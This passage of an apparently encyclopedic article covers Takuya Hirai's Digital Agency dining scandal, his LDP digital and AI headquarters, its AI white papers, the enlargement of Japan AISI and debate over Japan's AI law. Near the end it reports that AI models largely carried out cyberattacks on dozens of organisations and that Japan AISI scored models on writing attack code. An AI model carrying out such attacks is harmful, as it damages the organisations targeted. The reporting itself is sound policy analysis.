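Hirai said that he had paid his share. The Japan Times reported that the Digital Agency confirmed this on 27 September but said he had paid only in June 2021, after learning that the magazine was preparing its story. He voluntarily returned a month's salary. Koichi Akaishi, the agency's second-ranking official, took a pay cut for accepting three meals worth ¥120,000 in total, two of them with Hirai. NTT apologised for its poor understanding of the ethics code for government employees, which bars them from accepting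 favours from companies with an interest in their work. An NTT subsidiary supplied software to the Cabinet Secretariat, where Hirai's staff worked.

The timing of the payment is the most damaging part. In March 2021 the government had promised an investigation after communications ministry officials admitted dining with Sawada, The Japan Times reported. Hirai almost certainly knew about that scandal, yet he waited about three more months to pay for his own meals. Nothing the agency announced suggests that he gave NTT anything in return, but the new agency lost some credibility over the affair in its first month, when it was about to take on much of the state's technology buying.

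### Later reviews of the agency

Five more ministers have led the agency since October 2021, and most of its work has been done under them. But two later inquiries concerned features that date from Hirai's time.

In September 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, issued formal guidance to the agency about benefit accounts linked to the wrong people. Many of the errors happened at shared terminals in municipal offices, when one resident began to register before the previous one had logged out. Hirai's 2021 legislation had created the register of these accounts but did not require a system that allowed such errors. His successors opened registration in March 2022, and the government then offered people shopping points for signing up, which drew crowds to those terminals.

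The other inquiry was about outside staff. According to the Digital Agency's *コンプライアンス委員会（第10回）* (2025), a part-time employee worked for another employer during his agency hours between June 2023 and February 2025 and missed about 140 hours without good reason. The agency suspended him for a month in July 2025. It also held emergency training, made unit heads responsible for ethics among private-sector specialists, and began drafting stricter rules on second jobs and full-time remote work. Hirai's team chose to hire people who kept outside jobs, but the lax supervision in this case occurred under later ministers, Taro Kono and Masaaki Taira. One employee's absences are weak evidence about the other specialists, but the agency had been open for nearly four years before it began tightening rules for a risk that came with its hiring model.

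## Chairing the party's digital and AI bodies since 2021

Hirai has held no cabinet post since October 2021. He returned to policy work in the Liberal Democratic Party, and by the spring of 2022 he headed its Digital Society Promotion Headquarters (デジタル社会推進本部). He still held that post in May 2024, when the party published *Digital Nippon 2024*. By October 2026 he headed the newly formed AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters.

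He also returned as chair of the party's Public Relations Headquarters, a post he had first taken in 2017, and in that role unveiled the poster for the party's leadership election in August 2024. Takako Suzuki became chair in October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi became party leader.

As head of a policy headquarters, Hirai has had roughly the kind of influence he had as a committee chair in 2014, though AI has since become a much bigger subject.

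### Hirai and Masaaki Taira

Masaaki Taira, another LDP member of the House of Representatives, did more of the detailed work on AI. He led the project team inside Hirai's headquarters that wrote the party's first AI white paper in 2023. He was Digital Minister and the country's first minister for cybersecurity from 2024 to October 2025. Taira seems to have been acting head of the digital headquarters late that year. Japanese parties usually give that title to the chief's senior deputy, so it doesn't necessarily mean Hirai had stepped aside.

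Taira also heads the party's National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, a post he took after leaving the cabinet. Katsuhisa Kuramae and Yoshitaka Ito (2026) interviewed him in that role in *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(上)*. His headquarters makes its own recommendations, and on 14 May 2026 it issued *国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言* (2026), on cyber defence and the coming revision of Japan's national security strategy. Five days later the digital headquarters published its AI white paper, which also discussed cyberattacks at length.

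On paper, Hirai covers AI and digital policy and Taira covers cybersecurity. The line has become hard to hold now that attackers use AI.

### How the party writes its AI papers

The party holds hearings before it writes its AI papers. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) lists 26 sessions in an appendix, held between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. Most dealt with one subject each, such as defence, schools, data centres or self-driving cars, and officials from the ministry concerned often spoke alongside companies and researchers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke in March about artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

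A subcommittee on AI and web3 (services built on blockchains) ran this work with the help of seven outside experts. They included Takashi Asanuma, formerly the top official at the Digital Agency; Naoto Ikegai of Hitotsubashi University; and four lawyers. The subcommittee met on 23 April to settle the text. A summary is dated April, and the full text followed on 19 May. The party issues such papers under the name of the headquarters, and sometimes of the Policy Research Council above it, before urging the government to adopt them.

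The subcommittee heard from a wider range of speakers than the committee Hirai chaired in 2014, where nearly all the speakers came from companies. Besides companies, it heard from economists, a copyright organisation and groups worried about AI copies of performers' voices, though still not from a consumer or privacy group.

Foreign technology and payments companies spoke at six of the 26 sessions, and some had products to sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the company's plans for the Japanese market and its views on responsible AI. The head of Palantir's Japanese business, which sells data software to militaries, spoke at the session on defence. The party later recommended that some Japanese command systems be able to connect to allies' advanced software, with Japan keeping control of sensitive data. That would suit Palantir, but it may also have been the advice of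 Yoshihide Yoshida, the former head of Japan's armed forces, who spoke at the same session.

### The two papers of 2023

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the party issued *AIホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the summary of its first AI white paper. The party mainly called for a new national AI strategy, four years after the one Hirai had presented as minister. It also wanted Japan to build its own capacity to develop AI, use AI throughout government and encourage companies to adopt it. On regulation, it cited plausible falsehoods and sophisticated disinformation and argued that Japan should reconsider how much its rules should differ from those in Europe and America.

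The government set up an AI Strategy Council the next month. At the G7, which Japan chaired that year, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced international guidelines for developers of advanced AI. In *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), the headquarters listed its white paper among the causes of both. The white paper probably did speed up AI policy in Japan, but the G7 would almost certainly have discussed ChatGPT that year without it.

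That second paper, of 14 December 2023, was about safety. In it, the headquarters mainly asked the government to act urgently, arguing that other countries had already moved beyond writing rules. Its examples included the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States were creating and the guidelines on secure AI development drawn up by agencies from 18 countries. One week later Kishida announced that Japan would have an institute too. A government can hardly plan a new institution in a week, so officials must have been working on it when the paper came out.

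### The proposal to enlarge Japan AISI

The AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) opened in February 2024. It develops methods and standards for evaluating AI safety, and its office is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry. In December 2025, the LDP subcommittee's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) called for a much bigger institute.

The subcommittee wanted AI developers around the world to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. It also wanted more work on AI-enabled attacks and defences. To make this possible, the government was to double the institute's staff from 30 to 60 as a first step and use the institute's British counterpart as the benchmark.

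The party dated the proposal 19 December. That day, Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, to aim for 200 staff, "on a par with Britain". The Cabinet Office set out both texts and its plans in slides from early 2026, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*.

| Subject | LDP proposal, 19 December 2025 | Takaichi's instructions, same day | Cabinet Office plans, early 2026 |
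|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 as a first step | 200 | Nothing on numbers |
| Secondments | Every ministry to send staff | Gather people from all ministries, industry and academia | The institute to work out whom to ask for |
| Pay | Flexible and above civil service levels | Nothing in the published extract | Economy ministry and IPA to adjust pay rules |
| Control and funding | Cabinet Office to share control, with stable grants | Nothing in the published extract | Study stable funding and a change in the law |
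| AI summit in Japan | Consider holding one early | Hold one as early as possible | Aim for 2028 or later |

The first two columns are very similar, but the dates do not suggest that Takaichi was following the party. The subcommittee discussed its draft on 17 December, only two days before she spoke, and officials normally prepare a prime minister's instructions in advance. Her target was also more than three times the party's. It matches the figure of about 200 that the Cabinet Office gave for the British institute, so it most likely came from officials.

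Work on a larger institute had also begun well before December. Ministries discussed its future informally between May and July 2025. The government had set aside ¥8.8 billion for it in a supplementary budget, compared with ¥380 million the year before, and the party's own proposal urged the government to spend this money properly. On 26 November the subcommittee had heard from the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, and from Cabinet Office officials. Everyone used the same comparison with Britain, which is enough to explain why they agreed.

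The evidence of influence is stronger on pay and control. The Cabinet Office presented its plans as a response to the party's proposal and took up both requests, neither of which is in the extract from Takaichi's instructions. But the ideas may have started with the Cabinet Office's officials, since officials often find it useful to have the governing party ask for something they want. The proposal would give the Cabinet Office a share of control over the institute, and its officials had briefed the subcommittee three weeks earlier.

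Hirai's part in this is harder to see. The proposal names no individual, so it is weak evidence of what he personally achieved.

The case for a larger institute was strong. The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the Japanese institute, including people with other jobs, compared with more than 200 at its British counterpart. It acknowledged that the Japanese institute had mostly written guides for companies because it lacked the people and money to do more. The institute could not evaluate models by itself and was not checking them for hidden back doors.

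The institute has since done some of its own testing, and 春夏冬 reported that it scored models on their ability to develop attack code. Out of 16 points, the openly available GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. But the institute probably still had far fewer than 200 staff in late 2026. In May the party again asked for more staff, secondments and higher pay, and in October the government ordered that the institute be strengthened further.

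### AI White Paper 2.0

The party had published three AI white papers by 2025. In the fourth, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, the party mainly asked the government to redesign the state, industry and public services around AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

The party wanted Japan to control data, computing and models in areas such as defence and infrastructure, and to rely on foreign technology elsewhere rather than build everything itself. It also wanted Japan to make itself hard to replace through its strengths in chip-making materials and equipment. It asked the economy ministry to use a programme with ¥387.3 billion in the 2026 budget to develop a domestic model that would match the world's top models as a basis for AI agents by 2027. By the party's own account, Japan was well behind other major countries in AI investment, business use and skilled people,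 which makes success by that date unlikely.

Use of AI was also low. Fewer than a tenth of companies with under 100 employees used it, and Japanese schools ranked 54th of 55 in an OECD comparison. The party asked for training for 3,000 teachers that summer, help for small companies, and about ¥1 trillion over five years for AI in science. It also wanted to prepare for job losses, which may affect young workers more than experienced ones.

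The party also asked the government to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy unit and to consider merging the unit's functions in stages with the Digital Agency, which Hirai had founded. The government has moved some way towards what the party wanted. By October 2026 the Digital Minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, was in charge of revising the AI law and strengthening Japan AISI, work that had belonged to other ministers ten months earlier.

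### Light regulation and its critics

Japan's AI law, which the Diet passed in May 2025, is meant mainly to promote AI research and use. Article 16 lets the government investigate problems and give companies guidance, but companies that ignore the guidance face no penalties. The party regards the law as its achievement and traces it to a draft by members of its working group.

The Japanese Communist Party has gone furthest in rejecting this approach. On 1 October 2026 its legislators asked Takaichi and Furukawa to press the United States, China and other countries to halt and ban development of the most advanced AI, according to *最先端ＡＩ開発停止・禁止 米中など開発国に要求を* (2026) in the party newspaper, しんぶん赤旗. They argued that the race to develop it endangers the public.

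The LDP had set out its general answer, the "design of trust", in May. This approach combines rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and with better public understanding of AI. The party argued that regulation alone cannot make powerful AI safe and that choosing between strong and weak rules is the wrong way to frame the problem.

This is a reasonable answer to people who want more rules for Japanese companies. It does much less to address the Communists' objection, because good audits and well-informed users in Japan would not stop a foreign company from building a dangerous model. The LDP came closest to addressing that problem when it asked the internal affairs ministry to lead international talks on auditing especially powerful models and containing any that become a threat. The party did not propose a point at which development should stop.

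Artists and publishers complain that AI services copy their work without permission. In February 2026, TikTok's Japanese arm reported to the subcommittee about Seedance 2.0, a video generator. The party asked the government to demand explanations from services that often produce infringing material and to make licensing easier. It left open whether Japan needs a new law on copies of performers' voices.

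The party has also become less satisfied with its own law. In the white paper it conceded that the state had few effective ways to deal with AI problems that older laws do not cover, and that the government could no longer wait for a serious accident before legislating. It asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that defy requests under Article 16. It asked the government only to keep studying whether to make developers of important AI systems report on their safety arrangements.

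The government has started to reconsider the law too. On 22 October 2026 the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told Furukawa to review it, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Four days later the government's expert panel on AI strategy met, with plans for a working group to discuss amendments, the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The party had been asking for stronger powers since May, so it may deserve some credit for this. Whether the new law will contain penalties is still undecided.

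### The October 2026 meeting and Hirai's own views

When Hirai opened the first meeting of the new headquarters on 13 October, he told members that recent cyberattacks had very probably involved AI. He added that generations that use AI routinely have a different feel for it, and a different sense of its dangers, from those that do not. 春夏冬 took both remarks from a notice the party published on 15 October.

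In his second remark, Hirai may have meant that older politicians underestimate the danger because they rarely use AI, or that younger people have grown too comfortable with it. The first reading seems more likely, since he was speaking to legislators about a threat he considered real.

His concerns have changed with the technology. In 2019 his example of AI's risks was a biased hiring system, and by 2026 he was worried about attackers. He proposed no new rule in either remark. The detailed positions on penalties, audits and domestic models are the party's. As a former head of its digital headquarters, he presumably agrees with many of them, but they are not evidence of what he would have written himself.

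Taira told Kuramae and Ito that AI can now run an attack by itself after an initial instruction, making its own decisions and striking repeatedly. As a minister, he had predicted that AI would one day fight AI.

Both men were speaking after a series of attacks using AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people made decisions only about four to six times in each operation. In September 2026 the company described a suspected Russian espionage group that had used AI against more than 20 organisations, including European governments and defence companies.

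At the October meeting, Jack Clark described to members methods of attack and how AI might develop, using examples that the party did not publish. Members asked for closer ties between Anthropic, Japan AISI and the National Cybersecurity Office, which replaced the cybersecurity centre that grew out of the 2014 act.

Anthropic has information about these attacks that Japanese officials could not easily get elsewhere, and it had already signed a cooperation agreement with Japan AISI in October 2025. But it also sells the tools that the attackers misused and wants to expand in Japan. If the headquarters relies on Anthropic to understand the threat, it will need independent advice on how well the company's safeguards work. Japan AISI could provide that advice if it gets the staff. The party gave no date for the new headquarters' recommendations.
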